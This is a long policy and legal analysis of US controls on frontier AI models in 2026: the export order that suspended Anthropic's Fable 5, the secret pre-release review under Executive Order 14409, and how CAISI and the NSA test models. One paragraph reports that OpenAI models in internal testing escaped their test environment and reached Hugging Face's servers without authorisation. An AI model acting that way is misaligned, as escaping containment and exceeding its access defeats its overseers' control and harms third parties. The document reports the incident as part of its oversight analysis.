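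Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's withdrawal letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. CAISI, Commerce's testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic.

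Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Most promises that AI companies make to the government have no penalty attached, but Anthropic's do because Commerce can threaten to repeat the shutdown.

### How an is-informed letter works

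Most export rules apply to everyone who ships a given product, but BIS can also send a single company an is-informed letter, which privately tells it that it needs a licence for certain transactions, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop American firms from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule. The letter to Anthropic was far wider, covering every foreign person in the world.

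Lutnick cited two legal grounds, the regulation 15 CFR 744.22(b) and a section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), 50 USC 4817(b)(1), according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets the agency require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user". It applies to a short list of countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, so Anthropic was unlikely to obtain licences in the ordinary way.

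An "end use" means developing, operating, repairing or otherwise working on weapons and certain other military items in support of military intelligence. Asking a chatbot to find a software flaw doesn't easily fit that definition. An "end user" is any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a listed country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. If a GRU officer opened an account and used Fable 5 to prepare an attack, the end-user part of the rule would fit the case well.

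It is harder to see how a rule about roughly ten countries could cover a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. Commerce's best argument is that spies do not sign up under their own names and that Anthropic could not tell who its users were. Mayer Brown accept that officials had a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but call a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. A spy who can pose as a Canadian can also pose as an American, and Lutnick's order left Americans free to use the models. The same argument would also let BIS close almost any online service that a foreign intelligence agency might find useful.

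Section 4817 of ECRA lets Commerce control exports of a technology before it has a full set of export rules, but only after the government has identified that technology. The President must lead an interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and the process must include a period for public comment, according to the text on FindLaw. Commerce must then control the export of those technologies, and it may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", as quoted by LegalFix. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

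On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process, what evidence there was of a military-intelligence risk, and whether other models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Commerce could cite BIS's 2018 request for public comment on a list of candidate technologies that included artificial intelligence, but asking for views on a whole field is much less specific than identifying two models that a company had released three days earlier.

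Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to sign off on is-informed letters. When members asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House, Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When they pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

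Kessler's answer works for the military-intelligence regulation, which does not mention other agencies, but not for section 4817, under which Commerce's power over a technology depends on the interagency process. The regulation is therefore the better of Lutnick's two grounds, even though it was written for a much narrower purpose.

### The 4E091 question

Some press reports gave the letter another basis, 4E091, a control-list category that the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule created for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Lutnick did not cite it. Neither Mayer Brown's account of the letter's legal grounds nor the clause-by-clause summary in HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* includes a classification number.

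The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which works from the published letter, reaches the same conclusion but mistakenly treats category 4E091 as having ended with the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The unenforced rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, so in June 4E091 was still on the books but had no practical effect. Lutnick didn't need 4E091, because the military-intelligence regulation covers "any item subject to the EAR", whether or not the item is on the control list.

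### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Both of Lutnick's grounds require an export or a transfer. When someone in Toronto sends a prompt to Fable 5, a server runs the model and sends back text, but the weights don't move. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of the technology. Export law has long dealt with possession, but whether it covers access is much less clear and depends partly on where the user is.

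For a user abroad, export has its ordinary meaning of sending or taking an item out of the United States. BIS has consistently said that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The cloud industry has relied on them, and they were still on BIS's website in June. An agency can change its interpretation, but Lutnick did not explain in his letter why this one should change.

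Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is some evidence of that, but lawmakers sometimes write bills to confirm a power that an agency probably already has, and only the House has passed this one.

BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips is better evidence, because it requires a licence for the chips and not for the rental. If remote use were an export, BIS could have required a licence for the rental directly. BIS may have chosen the safer legal route, but five months after the letter to Anthropic, it was writing rules as though it needed a physical item to regulate.

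When a foreign user is inside the United States, nothing leaves the country, so Commerce has to rely on the deemed export rule. Under 15 CFR 734.13, the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If a chip company in Texas shows a confidential manufacturing process to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as sending the process to India, and the company may need a licence. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons for this purpose.

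A release happens when someone inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when people share the technology in speech or writing. The Harvard Law Review essay quotes a 2016 BIS rule, which explains that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that "potential access" is not one either. Someone chatting with Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, design or source code. Under the ordinary meaning of "release", that person has received a service and learned almost nothing about how Anthropic built the model.

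Some of Anthropic's own engineers, by contrast, work directly with the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the "cleanest fit" for export law. But a control limited to weights would not have affected ordinary users, and it would have locked out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

The treatment of ordinary software also weakens Commerce's case. Programmers write readable source code, and a compiler translates it into object code, which a machine can run but people can barely understand. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, so a company can give a foreign employee in the United States a working program without releasing the technology behind it. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the rule disregards that possibility. Harvard Law Review argues that the chance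 of someone reconstructing a model from its answers should be disregarded too.

For the June order, this comparison helps only with foreign users inside the United States, because the exception doesn't cover sending object code abroad, which is an ordinary export. For users abroad, the better argument is that Anthropic sends them no code of any kind.

Lutnick required a licence to export the models. If answering a prompt is not an export, Anthropic may have been free to keep both models running as long as it kept the weights away from foreigners. According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.) But a wrong guess risked criminal penalties, and Anthropic's lawyers had an hour and a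 half, so the order could be effective even if it was legally doubtful.

### Distillation and dangerous answers

The government's case starts from the fact that export controls have always covered intangible technology as well as goods. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the argument that if a bypass could give foreigners hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This argument explains why Commerce acted quickly, but it assumes that access to the model is an export. Commerce could defend that assumption in two ways.

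The government could argue that selling access to a model is similar to handing over technology, because a customer who collects enough answers can make a rough copy of the model. In this process, called distillation, a developer puts a huge number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can pick up much of the older one's ability even though its developer never sees the weights. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities in this way.

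The government has since made the same complaint. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, according to an American official, but that two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

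The advisory weakens the comparison with object code. Few people reconstruct source code from a finished program, whereas distillation is an established way to train a model. But distillation takes a very large number of answers, and one person's conversation with Fable 5 transfers hardly anything. The risk of distillation could support a licence requirement for customers who query a model on a massive scale, or for companies that officials have caught distilling. It gives little support to an order that also barred ordinary users, such as a French novelist who wanted help with a chapter. Lutnick's stated concern was also military intelligence, and a commercial AI company is not a military-intelligence service.

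Rozenshtein suggests a more promising theory, which applies export controls to a model's individual answers. The EAR defines "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and BIS's control list already includes some technology for developing software that breaks into computers. If a model gives a user in Moscow the information needed to build such software, the answer could be a controlled export even if the weights stay in the United States, just as an email from an Anthropic engineer containing the same information could be. This theory also avoids the problem of "release", since the user plainly receives the answer.

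But almost all answers contain nothing of the kind. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein notes that the two sides disagreed on exactly this fact. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick named the models, not their answers, and identified no controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Officials were also worried about future answers that no one had yet received, so there was at most potential access to them, which BIS does not treat as a release.

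BIS could avoid much of this trouble with a narrower order that specified kinds of information a model must not give foreign users without a licence and left the rest of the service unrestricted. It could also issue a public control. Mayer Brown suggest using 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS has not yet added to its permanent list, once officials have worked out which technical characteristics concern them. Every developer would then know what was restricted, instead of learning it from a letter to a competitor. But a public control on models would still not cover hosted access unless access counted as an export.

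### Open weights and free speech

Export law does not apply to published technology and software. Under 15 CFR 734.7, something is published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. A developer who posts a model's weights for anyone to download takes them outside the EAR. 4E091 also excluded published weights.

BIS also could not have used a letter to withdraw an open-weight model with the same hacking ability as Fable 5. Anthropic reported that Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software flaws that had alarmed officials. Moonshot has made the Kimi K2 series available for download, so foreign users cut off from Fable 5 could switch to a Kimi model. Controls of this kind most heavily burden developers who can still monitor their users and cut off access.

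Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also have claimed the exception for published software, because Fable 5 was so widely available. That claim is hard to make about weights the company had never shown anyone, but it still creates a problem for Commerce. If giving people access to Fable 5 releases the model, then offering access to anyone who signs up looks much like publishing it. Otherwise, there was no deemed export to license. Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners, so the exception would not help there.

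BIS could try to act earlier by sending a letter that forbids an American developer from publishing weights it is about to release. This would raise a free speech problem under the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards.

The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program in the early 1990s and wanted to publish its source code, but the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code like Bernstein's. The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for a final decision, and that applicants could not get prompt review in court.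 Lutnick's order to Anthropic had much the same defects.

The precedent has limited force. The appeals court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before that panel decided anything. The original ruling was also narrow. It protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and it did not hold that all software is speech. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads that way. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them could still make a respectable free-speech case. A company that sells access to a closed model would do better to base its argument on the model's answers, which are ordinary text that people want to read.

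### Challenging an export order in court

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued in federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Legion is an American company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials". Sanctions law protects such materials, but ECRA has no matching protection.

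Export orders are harder to challenge in court than most agency actions. A company can normally ask a court to set aside an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act, for instance because the agency misread the statute, ignored the evidence or skipped a required step. ECRA removes most of that protection, because section 4821 (official text on GovInfo) exempts actions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review.

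A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, or that the agency acted entirely outside its legal powers. Courts rarely accept the second argument, which usually requires a clear and serious overreach. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision doesn't help the challenger much, because it rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which ECRA is exempt. Anthropic could therefore have lost even with the better reading of "release", if a judge found Commerce's reading merely doubtful.

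Lutnick also weakened Legion's case by withdrawing the order a week after Legion sued, because federal courts do not usually decide disputes that are already over. They make an exception when a defendant voluntarily stops the challenged conduct but could easily resume it. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls, which would have helped Legion invoke that exception. No ruling on Legion's claims has surfaced. Anthropic had the most at stake and the strongest standing to sue, but it negotiated instead, and probably got its models back sooner than it would have by suing.

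While the legal question is unsettled, BIS can still threaten developers with another letter. The process in Trump's June executive order is optional. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what authority the government had to make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process, S&P Global reported.

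## Voluntary review before release under Executive Order 14409

The process that Kessler wanted companies to follow comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order against Anthropic. Developers may ask the government whether a new model is unusually good at hacking and, if it is, let officials examine it before any outside customer gets it. No law requires them to do either. Officials finished the detailed rules by 1 August but have kept them secret. Critics on the left and the right say the process is in effect a licensing system.

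### From Mythos to the signed order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human guidance. Instead of releasing it, the company shared it with 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their own software. Anthropic then planned to add another 70 organisations. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, the White House opposed the plan on national security grounds and questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. The White House had no formal power to choose Anthropic's customers, so its objection was an improvised version of the review that Trump later set up.

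Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during the government's own tests. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) cites a second official who said Mythos found flaws in such systems. The NSA declined to comment, so it's unclear how far the model got.

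Around the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, met technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos and similar models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were considering having the Pentagon test any model used by federal, state or local government. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a broader order was ready in May, but the White House pulled it after technology executives had already gathered for the signing. Trump worried that parts of it could slow American developers in their competition with China, according to Leodex's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order on Cybersecurity and Model Review*.

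The signed order has a 30-day review window, down from 90 days in the abandoned draft. That is a large concession because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and a competitor could overtake a model during a 90-day wait.

### Section 3 step by step

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the review, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. They had to create a standard set of tests to measure how well a model can hack. Both the tests and the score that counts as dangerous are classified. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are over the threshold and designates each one a "covered frontier model".

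Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for its risk categories. Cooley also expects the tests to change as models improve. If the threshold changes too, a developer can't use its last model's result to predict the result for its next one.

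A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. If the NSA designates the model, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". These organisations use their early access to find and fix weaknesses before hackers have a comparable model. A power station operator would be an obvious candidate. The government and the developer choose the partners together, but Trump set no criteria for choosing them.

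The 30 days end when partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Trump set no deadline for the NSA's decision and no minimum period of partner use, and he didn't specify what happens if the tests go badly. The government gets a month to learn what a model can do and to protect its own systems, but section 3 gives it no power to demand changes or stop the release.

Clause 3(c) confirms this by ruling out any reading of section 3 that would authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause limits only section 3, and Trump preserved agencies' existing powers elsewhere in the order, so it didn't stop Commerce from using export law against Anthropic ten days later. A developer couldn't enforce the clause either, because the Federal Register text includes the usual statement that the order gives nobody rights against the government.

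Most of the rest of the order concerns defence against hackers. Trump told agencies to strengthen military and civilian networks, look for grant money for AI tools that detect software flaws, and hire more security specialists. CISA is to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

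The order also created the Treasury-led clearinghouse, which the White House launched on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can use it to coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm what they find and decide which flaws to patch first. Joining is voluntary. Companies that share such information rely on a 2015 law that shields them from liability, and Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) notes that this protection was due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress extended it. A senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension.

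### An example with dates

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 February 2027 and follows the whole process. The NSA takes two weeks to test it, officials use their full 30 days, and partners then have exclusive access to it for four weeks.

| Day | Date | What happens | What the developer could lawfully do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 February | The developer asks whether the model is a covered frontier model | Release the model without asking |
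| 14 | 15 February | The NSA designates the model | Carry on as before, since the designation creates no duties |
| 14 to 44 | 15 February to 17 March | Officials examine the model | Refuse access, or allow a shorter period |
| 44 | 17 March | Trusted partners start using the model | Choose its own partners, or have none |
| 72 | 14 April | The developer releases the model to the public | Release it earlier, whatever officials found |

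Only the 30-day maximum comes from the order, and the other intervals are assumptions. A slow decision by the NSA could delay a cooperative developer longer than the examination would. The developer has the most control on day 0, because if it says nothing, the NSA has to wait for the public release and test the model as any other customer would.

The last column covers only duties under the order. A developer might still have promised the government access in a contract, and Commerce could respond to a refusal with an export letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

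### The unpublished framework

The order leaves the practical terms of the review to a "voluntary framework". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that on 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but wouldn't describe its contents or say when companies would start using it. Trump had classified the benchmark but not the framework, and the official replied that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

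Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before White House staff went through the final version with companies on 4 August. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the other companies allowed to know the details. Officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these talks, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Allied governments apparently had no better access, and it was unclear whether any of them could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

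Three people familiar with the framework said that it exempts open-weight models, although the order contains no such exemption (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The NSA may want a wider reach. Its deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

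Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House still had not released it. On 30 October the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. In such cases, however, agencies usually have to list what they are withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list:

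- The framework itself is seven pages long and has the date 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, includes discussion of legal authority between the National Cyber Director's office and Justice Department lawyers.
- The other 28 records, from 25 June to 17 September, are emails and one Commerce letter telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

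The government said it withheld the partners' names because they came from confidential customer lists. This suggests that developers propose partners from among their customers and officials approve or reject them. If so, this process favours organisations that already buy from a leading AI company.

The government relied partly on an exemption for national security secrets to withhold the framework. That exemption protects only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the framework since then, or the official may have been wrong. The available documents record no ruling on the question.

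Officials have not published a list of the models they have reviewed. The clearest public cases are Anthropic's Mythos 5, which returned in June to users the government had approved, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first released to only a small group at the government's request. Both happened before the framework was complete. The emails to AI labs, and therefore the selection of partners, continued until mid-September, but the list of records doesn't identify the models or labs.

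More may have happened in private. VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but he did not name any or explain what rejection involved. The framework was still secret then. The October list includes only the framework's July version, so there is no public evidence that officials have revised it.

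### Is it licensing in practice?

A licensing system makes an activity illegal until the government approves it. The order does not create such a system, since a developer can skip the review and release its model without breaking any rule in the order. Just Security adds that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt to require permits by executive order alone.

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, thinks the order's text matters less than what officials have done. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when they may be released to the public. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but thinks that together they do. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached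 a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done*, a post from 26 June 2026 that described the order as a disguised preapproval system.

GPT-5.6 is Conner's best example. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic. Instead it first released the model to a few partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI probably waited because it did not feel free to go ahead without the administration's approval.

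The administration maintains that the process is voluntary, and OpenAI's account partly supports this, since the company described a request rather than an order. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw a limited release as the best way to work with the administration towards wider access, but did not want this to become "the long-term default". A company might also agree to a delay because it shares the government's concerns. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative in April, when there was no order to comply with.

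But a company's consent means less when refusing could lead to a shutdown like Anthropic's. Even if the threat is legally weak, the pressure is hardly reduced, because the company has to lose access to its customers before it can ask a court to restore it. Just Security is probably right that a judge would strike down a formal permit requirement, but an informal request leaves a judge with no rule to strike down.

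"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the system seems to work for the few companies with the strongest closed models. It doesn't describe the whole industry, since developers of open-weight models are reportedly exempt and most other models are presumably below the threshold. The best evidence against Conner would be a developer that released a covered model over the government's objections and suffered no consequences, but there is no public example of this.

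In some ways the arrangement is worse for companies than a licence. A licensing statute usually sets criteria and a deadline, and lets applicants appeal. A licence also gives its holder some protection, which Anthropic did not get from the government's reported approval of Fable 5. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to make such a power temporary and subject to disclosure and judicial review.

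### Secrecy and the advantage to large firms

On 9 September more than two dozen groups, from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that the public can't hold officials to account for a process it can't see, and that Congress needs to know the rules before it writes its own. Conner warns that a president could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

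The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published the benchmark, developers could train models to score just under the threshold, and foreign intelligence services could learn which abilities the NSA fears most. Publishing partners' names could reveal a company's customers. The critics largely accept this. The coalition allows for withholding some portions, and Protect Democracy is not asking for the classified tests or thresholds. But these reasons don't explain why the government can't publish how long a decision takes, how an organisation becomes a partner or how a developer can challenge a mistake.

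Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

The coalition also objects that secrecy favours the largest AI companies. They know the rules and helped to shape them, while a smaller company with a promising model has to guess whether it will face a delay. A bank with early access to a covered model can also repair its systems weeks before a competitor without access. The White House official said in August that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A small developer avoids the burden of review while its models stay below the threshold, but it loses this advantage if it builds a model strong enough to be covered. Publishing the procedure would place little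 burden on the government.

The reported exemption for open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities needs a review before release more than a hosted one does. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models don't yet match the best American ones, which makes the exemption less risky today. Officials could drop the blanket exemption and still spare weaker open models from review, because those models would not reach the hacking threshold.

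### The NSA's role and the limits of a hacking test

The NSA helps set the threshold and decides which models exceed it. Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that no qualified outsider can catch the agency's errors. The NSA also has its own interest, since it breaks into foreign networks and could use a model that is good at hacking.

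Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure facilities and staff who work with the agencies, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The NSA and its partner agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners. She acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money, and that developers would resist anything that lengthened a 30-day review.

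The NSA's expertise is a strong reason to let it run the tests, but does little to justify sparing its results from outside review. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models for dangerous abilities and handle a sudden crisis over encryption. The NSA's director must consult other officials, including the head of CISA. But the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, so it may not provide much of a check.

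Critics also object that the threshold covers only hacking. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking, the NSA would have no reason to designate it. The AI Now Institute complains that the framework, as far as leaks reveal it, leaves out many central safety concerns. One argument for the narrow threshold is that Mythos had just demonstrated the danger of hacking, a subject the NSA knows well. CAISI can test for other dangers under its separate agreements with developers, but those agreements don't include the order's 30-day window or trusted-partner system, so a dangerous result in biology would not lead to the same precautions.

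A review before release can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and gained unauthorised access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, outside investigators found that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. The models had not been released, so a review timed to their release could not have prevented the attack.

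Officials already intervene earlier than the order's 30-day window before release. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it's unclear whether all of them did. Section 3 does not cover research inside the companies, and the request depended entirely on their cooperation.

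## Who tests the models, and what a test can show

The NSA keeps its hacking tests secret, so outsiders must judge government testing mainly from the published work of two civilian bodies, the Commerce Department's testing office (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has about eight times as much money and now publishes more about American models than CAISI does.

### From safety institute to CAISI

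The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and voluntary standards and does not regulate companies. The institute outlasted Biden's order because the department had set it up itself. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. By October 2026 it had much the same duties but a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match Trump's new term for AI.

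CAISI has no statute of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Without such a law, a commerce secretary can redirect or close the centre, and the centre can't make a company hand over a model.

CAISI relies on voluntary agreements instead. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. Late that year it used this access to test an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with AISI. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in spring 2026. CAISI also has an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI products before purchase.

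*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year. A new director lasted only days in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials would move there.

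Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. The critics have some reason to worry, since no law protects CAISI's findings and officials had already told it to pause its public reports. NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August, and a draft guide open for comment until February 2027, so the Associated Press slightly overstated the case when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But the list includes no evaluation devoted to an American frontier model since Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025.

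### How the agencies divide the work

CAISI leads the government's unclassified evaluations and concentrates on hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its work on hacking overlaps with the NSA's, but only the NSA can designate a covered frontier model. CAISI cannot restrict a model, but its work can support an agency that can. The head of BIS credited it with the analysis behind the June export order against Anthropic.

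Nuclear weapons are a special case because much of the relevant knowledge is secret by law. An evaluator without a clearance can't write realistic questions or mark the answers. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have that expertise. The agency has tested Anthropic's models since 2024 and helped the company build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. An interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI oversees, connects these specialists with the military and other departments.

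### How a capability test works

Evaluators start with a danger, such as a model that can break into company networks by itself, and turn it into tasks with checkable results. The simplest hacking task is a capture-the-flag challenge. Someone hides a piece of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. A cyber range is more demanding. AISI's ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to complete a chain of steps, each depending on the last.

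Because evaluators can't safely ask a model to help make a real biological or chemical weapon, they use written questions or uplift studies, which compare how well people do a harmless substitute task with and without the model's help. CAISI's draft guide covers uplift studies. CAISI also works with outside firms on question sets, including DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the data company Scale AI released in October, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported.

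The next choice is whether to leave the model's safeguards on. These include filters that block certain requests and training that makes the model refuse them. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer can obtain, while a test with them off measures what someone could do after bypassing them or stealing the weights. Only the developer can switch off a closed model's safeguards, so government evaluators need its help. Anyone can remove them from an open-weight model. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI warned that people who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, even if the safeguards resist trick prompts well.

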